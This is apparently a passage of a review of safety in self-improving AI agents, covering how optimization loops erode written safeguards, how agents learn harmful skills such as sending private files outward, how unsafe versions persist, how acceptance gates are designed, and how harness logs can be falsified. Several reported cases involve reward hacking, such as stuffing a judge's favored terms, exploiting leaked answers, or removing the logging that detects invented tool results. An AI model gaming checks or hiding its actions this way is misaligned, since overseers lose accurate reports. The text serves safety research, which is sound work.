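In AppWorld, removing a safeguard had almost no real effect on how many tasks DeepSeek solved. The paper calls this condition "drift", because noise then determines whether a deletion is accepted. The greedy gate accepted 48% of the proposed deletions, but it would have accepted an edit that changed nothing about 36% of the time, so much of that acceptance rate was due to noise. Five of its six loops ended unprotected, four of them with no safeguards left. A paired significance test accepted 4% of deletions and left none of its six loops unprotected. The greedy loops did not improve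 on ordinary tasks, as their final agents solved 36% of fresh ones, compared with 40% for the starting agent.

The paired test kept the safeguards because it rejected nearly everything. It would accept a real improvement of 7.5 percentage points in only 8% of decisions, compared with 96% for the greedy gate. In the researchers' simulation, a paired loop still has a 19% risk of ending up unprotected after 64 rounds, and a 77% risk after 200, if deletions keep coming at the same rate.

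### Safeguards deleted for a real gain

A significance test helps much less when a safeguard really does lower the score. In one version of OpsSim, the agent had only three steps per ticket, and following the safeguards used up those steps. DeepSeek solved 30% of ordinary tickets with all four safeguards and 100% with none. Deleting a safeguard therefore raised the score, and the paired test often accepted the deletion. Seven of 12 loops using the paired test ended unprotected, compared with 11 of 12 greedy loops. *Masked Erosion* calls this kind of loss "selection", in contrast to "drift".

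The researchers then varied the cost of a single safeguard. They allowed four steps, at which the safeguards cost DeepSeek nothing, but made the rule to ask an entry's owner before deleting it fail on a chosen share of tasks, because the owner never replied. This was the only safeguard that sufficed alone for DeepSeek. The table gives the number of paired loops, out of six, that ended unprotected:

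| Tasks per batch | Safeguard costs 3% of tasks | 8% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | – | – | 0 |
| 40 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 120 | 5 | 5 | – |

When the safeguard made agents fail 15% of tasks, all six agents kept it with batches of 20 tasks and all six lost it with batches of 40. Deleting the safeguard rescues the tasks on which the owner is silent and breaks no others, so every changed result is a win. Four wins in a row would occur by chance 1 time in 16, which misses the 5% threshold, but five would occur 1 time in 32, which meets it. A safeguard that fails 15% of tasks produces about three wins in a batch of 20 and about six in a batch of 40. In general, the smallest gain that a paired test can detect shrinks roughly with the square root of the batch size. Developers normally want that sensitivity, but here it also lets the test detect the gain from removing a safeguard that fails few tasks.

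The direction of this effect is better established than the exact figures. The researchers predicted it before running the loops. Their simulation predicted that about two of the six 20-task loops would lose protection, but none did, which was somewhat lucky. The 120-task batches repeated tasks from a pool of only 60, and counting each task once would have reversed four of the ten acceptances in the 120-task loops.

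The gates also accepted edits that weakened safeguards when no deletions had been planted. In 18 loops, a language model freely rewrote the instructions to make the agent cheaper to run. It seldom deleted a whole safeguard but often loosened the wording, for instance by requiring the account check only when the agent was already unsure. The gates accepted ten edits to safety text, seven of which relaxed a check. The ten edits raised success on fresh tasks by an average of 7.5 percentage points.

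### The same instructions under another model

The 57.5% came from one final set of safeguards, but the pattern was broader. The researchers took the final agents that were still protected under DeepSeek and ran them with Qwen3-30B. Those from gates without a significance test misused credentials in 30% of runs, and those from paired gates in 0.4%. The weaker model relied mainly on the owner label, which DeepSeek could do without as long as it had the match rule:

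| Safeguards kept | Runs with misuse under Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|
| Owner label and at least one other | 2 of 200 |
| Owner label only | 9 of 40 |
| No owner label | 89 of 200 |

Two safeguards may be interchangeable for one model but not for another, so a margin measured with one model may not hold for others. The size of the effect is weaker evidence about ordinary practice, because Qwen3-30B solved only about 5% of ordinary AppWorld tasks and few operators would choose it for this work. With two stronger models, the difference between the two groups of agents was only 2.5 percentage points. In some other benchmarks, strong models avoided the harm even after the researchers removed the written safeguards.

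The researchers also ran GEPA, an existing program that improves prompts, three times without modifying it. GEPA did not change the wording of the credential rules, but in two runs it rewrote the notes template to tell the agent to log in with the stored details. DeepSeek still followed the credential rules and caused no harm. Qwen3-30B misused credentials in 2 of 40 runs with one of these versions and 5 of 40 with the other, compared with 0 of 80 with the original. These seven cases came from fewer than seven tasks, so they show that the failure can happen but are too few to estimate how often. A language-model judge that looked for weakened safeguards marked them all as intact, because the change was outside the text it checked.

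### What it costs to keep the safeguards

An obvious remedy is to test for harm more thoroughly. In one version, a candidate that had passed the greedy gate also had to pass 120 runs on trap tasks. A stricter gate tested the overlap itself: it removed each safeguard from the candidate in turn, a procedure called ablation, and accepted the candidate only if it stayed protected every time. These are the AppWorld results, with six loops per gate:

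| Gate | Loops left unprotected | Mean final margin | Misuse under Qwen3-30B | Ordinary tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5 | 0.33 | 48% | 36% |
| Greedy, with about 4 harm tests per batch | 1 | 0.83 | 40% | 41% |
| Greedy, with 120 harm tests per version | 0 | 1.17 | 21% | 44% |
| Greedy, with 30 harm tests per ablation | 0 | 1.33 | 4% | 37% |
| Paired test | 0 | 1.83 | 0.4% | 39% |

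The large audit prevented harm under the current model, but five of its six final agents were one deletion away from being unprotected. This limitation applies only where safeguards overlap. In a variant of OpsSim where each trap had exactly one effective safeguard, the same audit rejected all 23 deletions that the greedy gate had accepted.

The paired test looks best in this table because none of the deletions brought a real gain. In OpsSim with three steps, where they did, the ranking changes:

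| Gate | Loops left unprotected, of 6 | Ordinary tickets solved |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5 | 100% |
| Paired test | 4 | 100% |
| Greedy, with about 4 harm tests per batch | 4 | 99% |
| Greedy, with 30 harm tests per ablation | 0 | 65% |
| Owner-confirmation rule made read-only | 0 | 95% |

The ablation gate kept three safeguards to preserve the overlap, which lowered the success rate by 35 percentage points. Making only the owner-confirmation rule read-only, so that the system discards any edit to it, lowered the rate by 5 points. This second method worked because the researchers already knew from the 16 combinations which safeguard mattered. It preserved no overlap, since the loops still deleted the unprotected safeguards that reduced success.

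Making safety text read-only also doesn't prevent harmful additions elsewhere. The researchers froze all the safety text in four loops with free rewriting, and the final agents solved 73% of ordinary tasks, the best result of any gate in that setting. But one of these agents had acquired a tip, outside the frozen text, that discouraged extra account checks. The ablation gate tests whole safeguards, so it can miss weaker wording within one. In all three of its free-rewriting loops, it let the wording of the match rule become weaker.

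Because the deletions were planted, these rates measure how gates respond to pressure on safeguards. The researchers state that the rates do not estimate how often real optimizers remove safeguards. The researchers also registered 177 predictions before the relevant runs, of which 113 held, 49 failed, 9 held in part and 6 could not be scored. Of the 14 tests behind the main claims, seven held. Three others found a weaker effect than predicted, though in the predicted direction, and two found a stronger one. In the remaining two, a gate that tested for harm protected less well than expected.

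### Unsafe habits stored as skills

A self-improving agent can also become less safe by adding something, for example a skill that combines a useful procedure with a harmful step. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "skill misevolution" for cases where an agent learns such a skill from a harmful task and later repeats the harm on a harmless one. In one example, a user asks a coding agent to set up a routine that also sends private configuration files to an outside address, and to save it as the standard procedure. Many tasks later, someone asks only for the standard setup, and the agent sends the files again.

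Their benchmark has 25 episodes, each with 21 tasks. Three blocks of three harmful requests alternate with three blocks of related harmless ones, and the agent updates its skills after each block. The last three tasks are harmless and run in a new session. The researchers erase everything except the skills between tasks. They also checked beforehand that an agent without learned skills completes the harmless tasks safely, so later harm should come from the skills. They tested 21 combinations of four agents and six skill-learning methods, all with the same underlying model, MiniMax-M2.7.

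All 21 combinations wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved one in the new session, and 15 caused harm there. Harm occurred in 13.1% of new-session tasks on average. When the researchers replaced the harmful requests with harmless ones, the rate fell to 1.5%, and the agents still completed about half of the tasks.

Developers would not have noticed the problem from a score for useful work. Learning skills raised the completion rate on harmless tasks in 15 of the 21 combinations, but it also made agents more likely to carry out harmful requests in 17. Two of the methods keep changes based on task success, and this benchmark counted a completed harmful request as a success. One of them, SkillsVote, led to harm in 18.7% of new-session tasks with Claude Code and 2.7% with OpenClaw. The other, SkillOpt, adopts an edit only if it raises the score when the agent repeats earlier tasks, and it led to harm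 in none of the new-session tasks with any agent. Mao and colleagues did not isolate the reason for this difference, and the two methods also store and retrieve skills differently.

In two combinations that the researchers studied more closely, three harmful requests were enough to raise the average rate of harm from 16.0% to 35.3%, and nine raised it to 41.3%. The starting rate of 16.0% is puzzling, because the same two combinations caused harm in only 2.7% and 5.3% of tasks in the experiment where every request was harmless. The increase is therefore more informative than the rates themselves.

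Mao and colleagues also tested a remedy, SafeEvolve. When the agent writes a skill, a language model marks unsafe passages, and a second component may delete or narrow them but may not add text. Later, the system ranks skills by usefulness minus risk and retires those that have led to harm. These are the results on OpenClaw's new-session tasks, averaged over two learning methods:

| Protection | Tasks that retrieved an unsafe skill | Tasks with harm | Tasks completed |
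|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Same controls, usefulness signals only | 30.7% | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SecureClaw (fixed security rules) | 24.7% | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve, with checks on usefulness | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |

SafeEvolve greatly reduced the retrieval of unsafe skills, but its advantage in preventing harm is less clear. The version that used only usefulness signals achieved 13.3 points of the 17.3-point reduction in harm and completed far more tasks. SecureClaw, which hardens the agent's setup with fixed rules, had a harm rate within one task in 150 of SafeEvolve's and also completed more tasks. SafeEvolve has a stronger case in leaving fewer unsafe skills for the agent to retrieve in later tasks, but the experiment ended after three tasks and did not test whether this matters in the long run.

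Language models judged both harm and completion. On 450 records that three people had also labelled, the main judge agreed with their majority label 93% of the time, about as often as the people agreed with each other.

### Failures that outlast their discovery

Rejecting harmful changes does not remove harm that is already in the current version. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* describes the evidence on repairing the later versions of a faulty system as sparse. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from small programs that decide whether an agent may carry out a protected action.

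The original program asks for permission before every action. Language models then edit it to make fewer permission checks. One typical edit stores the answer and asks again only when the permission's version number changes, and the edited program passes every test. The researchers then change the environment so that a permission can depend on someone else's, and that person can withdraw it without changing the version number. The edited program keeps acting after the permission is withdrawn, while the original remains correct.

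Zhang and colleagues followed 48 such histories, using parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine and of OpenEvolve, another system that keeps an archive of programs. When the system chose programs by their stored scores, it kept the same unsafe program until the end of 100 edits in 22 of the 48 histories, although every affected archive contained a correct program. When it retested the archive under the new conditions before choosing, it selected no unsafe program on the main tests. In a matched comparison over 60 edits, a separate set of tests that combined events in new ways found 25 unsafe programs when the system used stored scores and 3 when it used refreshed ones.

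The effect of retesting depended on which program the system retested. In another 72 histories, retesting only the program that the editor would revise next left 22 unsafe programs in operation, the same number as with no retesting. Retesting the program about to run left none on the main tests.

A failure can also persist when the scores are current. If the incumbent and all candidates fail, most acceptance rules keep the incumbent, so the unsafe program continues to run. In a follow-up with 198 histories, there were 346 cases of an unsafe program in force after full testing had begun. In every case, the gate had rejected all the proposals and kept the same faulty code. All but one of these cases came from Qwen3 Coder, the weakest of the three editors.

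Returning to the original program ended the unsafe operation, but this was guaranteed because the researchers knew that program was correct. Outside the laboratory, an old version may also have become unsafe, so the system has to retest it before returning to it. When the researchers introduced a requirement that no stored program met, the safe option was to pause until a repair passed. The repair took one round in 23 of 24 histories and two in the other.

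Repairs also depended on which version of the program the editors changed. Three editors had six rounds to fix 42 programs that had become unsafe. At the end, 14 programs were still unsafe when the editors worked from the faulty code, compared with only one when they worked from the original program. Stronger editors hardly needed the original. Starting from the faulty code, GPT-5.6 Sol repaired all 42 programs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 41. However, 39 of Sonnet's 66 histories in the follow-up had run an unsafe program at some point, even though all 66 ended with a correct one.

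These protections reduced the savings from self-improvement but did not remove them. Across 288 histories, editing for efficiency without them cut running costs by 61%, but only 193 of the final programs were fully correct. With the full set of tests from the start, all 288 were correct and the saving was 43%, excluding the cost of testing. When each accepted version handled only one batch of work, testing cost more than the edits saved, but when each handled 100 batches, the total cost, including tests, was about 63% of the original program's.

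## Rules that require safety information before a change is adopted

A behavioural test can miss the loss of a safeguard if another safeguard still blocks the harm, as in *Masked Erosion*, but comparing the old and new files would show the deletion. Some acceptance rules therefore require safety metadata about a candidate as well as a good score. Most of these rules exist only as designs, and none of the papers described here measures how many of a real agent's harmful changes such a rule lets through.

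### What safety metadata can reveal

| Item | What it records | Harm it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Tools, files, accounts and network access that the candidate gains | An agent that solves the same tasks but can now send private data out |
| Safeguards | Edits to safety instructions, confirmations, tests or logs | A deleted check that no task depends on |
| Origin | The sessions, documents or people that supplied the evidence | A rule learned from an attacker's text or from one lucky success |
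| Safety tests | Which tests ran, on which version, and the results | Dangerous behaviour that the task score ignores |
| Rollback | The version to restore and everything that depends on the change | Damage that would outlast its discovery |

Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, would also record who verified each update.

The origin of a change matters even when its content is correct. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* describes a benchmark in which an agent receives the same statement either from a source that is allowed to authorise an action or from one that is not. After the agent condenses its memory, the stored wording may no longer show which source the statement came from. The agent might then treat a customer's claim that large refunds need no approval as if it were a manager's instruction.

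A rollback path has to undo whatever the system derived from the change. The same survey cites SkillJack, an attack that plants malicious records for an agent to turn into skills. Deleting the original records left 80% of these attacks working. Some effects cannot be rolled back. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) notes that restoring a robot's software does not repair an object the robot has damaged.

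*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026) proposes a rule that combines several of these items. A candidate would have to improve performance on unseen tasks, meet a safety threshold and add no more than a set amount of risk. It could change only permissions in an approved set, and it would need a complete record of its origin and a way to roll it back. Yang reports no implementation.

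### Evidence-Governed Evolution

Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, sets out a more detailed design called Evidence-Governed Evolution. A candidate goes through five steps:

1. An audit service freezes the candidate, so that nobody can adjust it to the tests.
2. The service draws fresh tasks and compares the candidate with an older version. For the main objectives this is the incumbent, and for protected capabilities it is a fixed reference version.
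3. On a separate sample, the service compares the everyday evaluator, such as an LLM judge, with a more trusted procedure, such as an exact check or a panel of people.
4. The service applies the three acceptance conditions below.
5. If all three hold, the candidate enters a trial deployment with limited users, tools or traffic. The system adopts it if it meets criteria set in advance, and otherwise restores the incumbent.

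The acceptance conditions are:

Δᵣ ≥ δᵣ for at least one main objective r

Δᵣ ≥ −εᵣ for every protected capability r

Gₘ = true for every mandatory check m

Here Δᵣ is the true change in measure r according to the trusted procedure, δᵣ is the smallest gain worth having, and εᵣ is the largest loss the developers will tolerate. The mandatory checks cover areas such as tool permissions, data access, spending limits and human approval. Developers must fix the measures, margins and checks before they see any results.

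Suppose a candidate raises task success by 5 points (the required gain is 2) and loses 1 point on a protected capability (the limit is 3), but also gives the agent a tool for sending email that is not on the list of permitted tools. The candidate meets the first two conditions and fails the third, so the rule rejects it, and would do so even if the gain were 50 points. A rule that combined everything into one score could accept the same candidate. If it deducted 3 points for an unapproved tool, the net gain would be 5 − 1 − 3 = 1. A large enough gain would outweigh any fixed penalty.

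The agent can still get the tool if someone with the authority adds it to the list. The 5 points may be a good reason to ask for it, but under the rule they are not enough to approve it. The check also depends on how developers define access. An agent that could already run shell commands might send email that way without any change to the list of tools.

The fixed reference prevents the slow decline that SEAL's allowance for small losses could permit. With a margin of 3 points, the total loss is at most 3 points, no matter how many changes are adopted. If developers replace the reference, a separate test limits how much worse the new one can be, and these limits add up to a known maximum loss.

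The first condition can block repairs. For example, a change that restores a lost confirmation step may slow the agent slightly and improve none of the main objectives. The rule would then reject it unless the developers had made safety one of those objectives.

### A simulation and its sample sizes

Nobody knows the true changes, so the rule replaces each Δ with a cautious estimate:

L = d̄ − √(2 ln(1/e) / n) − w̄ − √(8 ln(1/c) / m)

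d̄ is the average gain that the everyday evaluator measures on n fresh tasks, and w̄ is the average amount by which it overrates the gain on m calibration tasks. The two square roots are Hoeffding margins like those in the Statistical Gödel Machine. The error allowances e and c shrink with each candidate, so that the chance of ever accepting one that fails either of the first two conditions stays within a set limit.

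Lonkar tested this part of the rule in a simulation without a real agent. Each of the 3,000 simulated runs had ten candidates. On average, half of the candidates raised the main objective by 25 points and half lowered it by 10, and the rule required a gain of 5. When the evaluator overrated candidates by 25 points, a version without the calibration step accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 runs, while the full rule accepted no harmful candidates in any run.

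These results follow almost directly from the settings. A candidate that loses 10 points but is overrated by 25 appears to gain 15, well above the required 5. About 3 in 3,000 runs would contain no harmful candidate by chance, so the uncalibrated version probably failed in every run that contained one. When the evaluator overrated candidates by 10 points or not at all, neither version accepted a harmful one. Calibration also needs representative tasks. In another test, the evaluator overrated candidates by only 5 points on the calibration tasks but by 25 on the audit tasks, and the full rule accepted a harmful candidate in all 3,000 runs.

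The need for large samples is a serious obstacle. With 5,000 observations in each sample, the full rule accepted only 53% to 76% of the helpful candidates, although each gained 25 points. With 20,000, it accepted all of them. The candidate with the email tool gained 5 points, and the required gain was 2. With three measures and a total error limit of 5%, that candidate would need about 106,000 tasks in each sample to have an even chance of passing the first condition, even if it were the first candidate. With 40 tasks, the two margins add up to 1.54, which is more than the largest possible gain of 1.

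Calibration accounts for much of this figure. If an exact check scores the tasks, the rule can skip calibration, and the figure falls to about 12,000. Lonkar notes that margins based on the actual variation in results could reduce it further. The mandatory checks don't need such a sample, so a developer could combine them with a less demanding statistical test, such as PACE.

The trial deployment is meant to expose problems that the audit tasks miss, such as failures under heavy load. The candidate is not allowed to change itself during the trial, because the version being observed would then no longer be the one that passed. For agents that can alter records or trigger outside processes, Lonkar suggests running the candidate without letting its actions take effect, or requiring approval for them. Restoring the old configuration would not undo actions the agent had already taken.

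### Release gates with checked logic

Many mandatory checks are ordinary program logic, so developers can test them exhaustively. Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, did this with a model of the acceptance gate in Antahkarana, an open system for running agents. The gate has to satisfy five invariants, which are properties that must hold for every possible input:

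- The gate adopts a change only if it brings a verified improvement and has passed adversarial safety tests.
- The component that proposes changes cannot edit the acceptance criteria.
- The system can undo any adoption in one step.
- The gate never adopts a change on the strength of old tests alone.
- The gate relies on externally verified correctness, not on the model's stated confidence.

Suppose a simplified gate receives three inputs: whether the score rose, stayed the same or fell; whether the candidate passed the safety tests; and whether those tests were fresh. Of the 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations, the gate should accept only the one in which the score rose and the candidate passed fresh tests. A program can try all 12 and report any wrong decision. If the gate accepted ties, the program would find the error when it tried an unchanged score with a pass on fresh tests.

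Soni's model has 72 possible inputs, and the gate satisfied all five invariants on every one. To show that the checker could detect faults, Soni also ran it on five deliberately broken gates, one for each invariant, and it detected all five.

This proves that the modelled gate follows its rules, but its inputs can still be wrong. If a faulty scoring script records a loss as a gain, the gate can accept a harmful change without violating any invariant. Soni acknowledges that the running code may differ from the models and that all the results come from Soni's own tests.

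In one run with a small language model, the gate adopted a strategy that raised accuracy on unseen questions from 20% to 70%. It rejected a candidate that only increased the model's stated confidence and another that lowered accuracy. Two correct rejections are too few to estimate an error rate.

Antahkarana can also change its own safety policy. It may adopt a stricter rule automatically, but a person must approve a looser one. A program determines whether a change is stricter or looser, regardless of how the proposer describes it. In Soni's example, the system began notifying someone at a risk score of 0.59 instead of 0.80. This prevents the system from loosening its policy unattended, but restrictions can accumulate until somebody reviews them, and too many notifications may hide the important ones.

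### Metadata as another self-report

The main objection to safety metadata is that the system may write it itself. An agent that misunderstands its own edit may complete the form but wrongly state that it left every safeguard intact, just as it may write a test with the same mistake as its code.

An outside program can compute many of the same items:

| Item | Declared by the system | Computed outside the system | What the computed version can miss |
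|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | A list of the access it needs | Differences between old and new permissions, and the tools used in a trial | Harmful new uses of existing access |
| Safeguards | A statement that they are intact | Differences between the old and new files | Harmful text elsewhere, as in the notes template that GEPA rewrote |
| Origin | The sources it names | A log of what the proposer read | False information in a genuine source |
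| Safety tests | A report that they passed | A fresh run on the frozen candidate | Harm that no test covers |
| Rollback | A statement that the change is reversible | A trial restoration of the old version | Outside actions that nobody can reverse |

Comparing the declared and computed versions can itself expose a problem. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (2026) compares the capabilities a skill declares with those in its code and instructions. Any capability that is present but not declared is an undisclosed privilege. For example, if a skill declares access to files and the network, but its code reads files and passwords, the access to passwords is undisclosed. Researchers have long made such comparisons for phone apps and browser extensions, which have standard lists of permissions. According to *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), agent skills have no comparable list,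 so there may be little to compare with the code.

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) applies the idea to agents that write programs with mathematical proofs of correctness. Each program comes with a list of the places where its proof relies on an unproved assumption. A separate tool finds these places in the code and reports a failure if they don't match the list exactly. No party outside the agents' environment signs the lists yet.

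The metadata must also describe the version that the system will run. A hash can help check this, because it is a short code calculated from a file that in practice changes whenever the file does. The system in *Ouroboros* (2026), which lets a coding agent develop itself, hashes each edit before and after review, so a change made in between would show. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) suggests tying an agent's credentials to a hash of its prompt, model, tools and memory. Any self-modification would then cancel its access until it received new authorisation. However, an agent's memory may change with every task, so applying this suggestion literally could require constant reauthorisation.

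### How well anyone can check the records

Test results and origin logs depend on records of what an agent did, which the harness normally writes. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found that in all of them only the harness wrote these records. This is a particular problem for self-improvement, because a candidate may edit the harness.

The researchers made one harness omit a model reply from its records in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in 14 others. The harness protected its records with a chain of hashes, which verified correctly in all 28 runs because the hashes could only reveal changes made after the harness wrote the records. Records can also be incomplete without deliberate falsification. Unmodified SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, left tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 runs.

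Careful reading was not enough to detect such problems. Dai and colleagues made one change in each of 115 records and asked language models and people whether each record had been altered:

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

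When the models answered questions about a run, they also overestimated the share of their evidence that came from sources other than the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points.

Dai and colleagues propose that a separate program keep a second record, or ledger, outside the harness. It logs messages between the harness and the model, processes that start and files that change. Entries found only in the ledger are omissions, and entries found only in the harness's record are inventions or alterations. In a test on 84 runs with rules fixed in advance, this comparison found 64 of 66 alterations. The check for inventions and alterations flagged none of the 84 unaltered records, and the check for omissions flagged only tool calls that SWE-agent had dropped.

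In an earlier test, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. After the researchers extended their list of exceptions, it flagged one unaltered record.

The process log is needed when a harness gives false results to the model as well as the reader. In 11 runs, the researchers changed a failing test result to a pass before it reached either the model or the record. The message log also showed a pass, but the process log showed that the test had failed. A ledger can therefore help confirm that a safety test ran and how it ended, but not that it tested for the right harm. The experiments used five harnesses and 14 short tasks, and none involved a decision about self-modification.

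### The case against heavy requirements

Each requirement adds work and delay, and a strict rule can reject useful changes. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) recommends matching the requirements to the damage a change could do. For example, an agent could store a fact about one software project for limited use and recheck it when needed, while a change to the harness might require tests on unseen tasks and a rollback plan. Gong and colleagues also favour stronger checks for changes with wider effects. Lonkar proposes that developers assign the risk level before the evaluation, so that a good score cannot influence it.

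The risk of a change can be hard to judge in advance. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that a skill with permission to write files can edit the standing instructions that an agent reads when it starts work. The skill can then affect sessions where nobody uses it, so a change that looks local may need the stricter checks.

Soni reports that Antahkarana's controls added only 0.021 milliseconds to a model response of about 270 milliseconds. That figure covers ordinary requests but not the testing of candidates, where a strict rule adds substantial work. Performance can drop only slightly if developers know exactly what to protect. In *Masked Erosion*, making one safeguard read-only lowered performance by 5 points.

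A slow gate can also cause harm, because a version with a dangerous fault stays in use while its repair waits for approval. Antahkarana partly addresses this by adopting stricter rules automatically, so some repairs would not have to wait for a person. For other faults, developers could pause the agent or restrict its access until a repair passes.

Systems or developers may also fill in the forms without testing anything. Where a rule requires a complete record of a change's origin, it is easy to check that no field is empty, but a complete record may still be false. One reply to this objection is to require predictions that can turn out wrong. In *HarnessX* (2026), each edit comes with a list of the tasks it should fix, the tasks it might break and a sign that should appear in the logs if it takes effect. After the next round, another component compares these predictions with the records.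 Antahkarana tests predictions about policy changes before adoption and closes any proposal whose predicted effects turn out to be wrong.

Predictions about task results do not test safety, since a system could predict its scores perfectly while widening its own access. A useful safety prediction would have to be just as specific, for example that the agent will still ask before it deletes a file. An outside program could then test that prediction on tasks designed to give the agent a reason to delete files without asking.

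## What developers report from working systems

Developers who use self-improving systems for real work sometimes describe what went wrong. These reports can show that a failure happens outside experiments and how its cause led to the change the system adopted. They don't measure how often the failure happens, because developers report only the failures they notice and seldom check every accepted change.

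*Ouroboros* describes one instance of an agent that rewrote its own code while talking with about 3,600 people over 161 days in 2026. Its records list 1,522 reviewed attempts at self-editing and a recent block rate of 63.5%. The developers do not report how many of the blocked edits were harmful, or how many harmful edits got through.

### Four sources of a wrong score

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Vansh Wahi describes several months of running loops in which a language model, the optimizer, rewrites prompts for contract analysis, legal compliance and code assessment. Wahi recorded eleven kinds of failure and sorted them into four classes by where the score went wrong:

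| Class | Fault | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Judge bias | The judge's ratings are wrong in a consistent direction | A judge gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to a program whose memory leak would crash it under load. A human expert gave it 1. |
| Harness or metric | The code around the judge miscalculates the score | A new prompt changed the format of the answers, and the scoring script crashed on correct ones. |
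| Reference labels | The answer key is wrong | A test case required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. |
| Reward hacking | The optimizer raises the score without improving the work | A prompt filled the agent's explanations with the judge's preferred terms. Their pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding defects. |

Four rounds of changes to the judge's rubric did not remove its bias or increase its exact agreement with the reference ratings. Agreement then rose from 42.6% to 51.9% when Wahi made the judge write its reasons before its score. The judge matched the reference ratings on five more of the 54 software projects, but only three more than with the original rubric. A model had also produced the reference ratings for 39 of the projects, so this is weak evidence that writing reasons first helps.

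### How a wrong label removed correct rules

One of Wahi's cases began with a bug in the program that turned human reviewers' feedback into an answer key:

1. The program looked for a particular piece of text in each record. If the text was missing, it labelled the contract clause as compliant, even when the reviewer's comment described a violation.
2. As a result, the answer key listed an agreement without its mandatory tax clauses as compliant.
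3. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, and the judge, following the key, marked the report as a false alarm.
4. The optimizer treated the false alarm as the failure to fix and deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt.
5. The agent now agreed with the key more often, so its score rose although it had become worse at the task.

Someone had to compare the labels with what the reviewers had written to find the error. A more accurate judge would not have prevented it, because the judge applied the label correctly. More test runs would have repeated it, and so would tests on unseen cases labelled by the same program.

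### How a broken prompt won

In an early prototype, the loop was improving an LLM judge that rated code from 1 to 5. It accepted changes based on the average difference between the judge's ratings and the reference ratings. The optimizer replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder, which left the judge with no grading criteria, so it returned text without ratings. When the harness could not find a rating, it silently recorded a 3. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the loop accepted the broken prompt, and only a human audit caught the problem.

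A constant score can have a lower average error than a working judge. Suppose people rate four programs 2, 3, 3 and 4. A judge that ranks them correctly but scores them all one point too high gives 3, 4, 4 and 5, for an average error of 1. A constant 3 has an average error of 0.5, although it contains no information about the programs. The gate would have rejected the broken prompt if the harness had counted an unreadable answer as a failure.

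### Suspiciously perfect scores

In some of Wahi's early test runs, agents had obtained the reference answers. These runs scored 100% on all six sets of tests where Wahi compared them with clean runs, which scored between 35.3% and 88.9%. An acceptance rule can't work when agents have the answers, because the incumbent and a harmful candidate would both score 100%. A rule that accepts ties would adopt the candidate.

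The faulty test case about the full stop exposed the problem by accident, because the compromised runs passed it and no agent could have done so without exploiting the tests. Wahi now plants an impossible case, called a canary, in each set of tests, so that a perfect score triggers an audit before the loop promotes anything. A canary can miss an exploit that raises the score without making it perfect. It would also have missed the broken prompt, which reduced the error by only 0.04.

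Zhang, Hu and colleagues report another misleading perfect score in an appendix to *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). They asked the system to stop a coding agent from inventing tool results, such as the output of a test it never ran. In a run of 150 rounds, one agent reached the maximum score of 2.0 without solving the problem, by removing the logging used to detect invented results. Another agent partly fixed the problem and scored 1.67, so a rule that keeps the highest-scoring agent would have chosen the wrong one. The researchers had hidden the detection code from the agents. They report that such exploits were more frequent when the code was visible, but give no counts.

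### Checks that outrank the judge

Wahi's later system, PROCTOR, divides the work so that no component can both propose a change and apply it. One language model diagnoses failures, a second drafts a patch to the prompt, and a third, called the Teacher, reviews the patch. A separate coordinating agent runs the tests and applies approved patches. If S is the current prompt and p the patch, the system applies p only if

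M(p) = 1 and T(p) = 1

and keeps it only if

R(S with p) ≥ R(S)

M is 1 if the patch passes every mechanical check, T is 1 if the Teacher approves it, and R is the measured pass rate on the training cases. The mechanical checks normally require that the patch:

- adds at most one example;
- edits at most two instructions;
- doesn't tell the agent to read files, browse, run commands or call outside services;
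- leaves a prompt that the system can still read, with the same declared output format.

A patch that fails any of these checks is rejected, even if the Teacher would approve it. The Teacher can also reject a patch that passes them, but it cannot keep one that lowers the pass rate.

Over about 50 rounds, Wahi counted 13 rejections or reversals. Six were patches that lowered the pass rate after the Teacher had approved them, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The 13 also include the broken prompt, although Wahi says the gate had promoted it. Nobody counted the harmful patches that passed, so these figures do not give a harmful acceptance rate.

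The rule still depends on correct labels. Deleting the tax rules would raise R again, so only an objection from the Teacher could stop the deletion. Most of the test sets had fewer than 20 cases, so one case changes the pass rate by more than 5 percentage points. Wahi used a single family of models, can't release the system, and warns readers not to infer how common the eleven failures are.

### A keep-or-revert rule at Google

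Google develops frontier models, and Pan, Rungta and colleagues (2026), in *RecEvolve*, describe how a system of research agents there accepts changes. The agents improve a recommendation model, not their own code. After each training run, the system keeps the change only if

main metric > τ + ε, and the secondary metrics stay at or above a threshold

where τ is the best main score so far and ε is a margin. Otherwise it restores the previous version. In 41 runs over about two days, the main ranking score rose from 0.480 to 0.575. The final model then raised user satisfaction by 3.77% in a test with live users, which is good evidence for that model but not for each accepted change.

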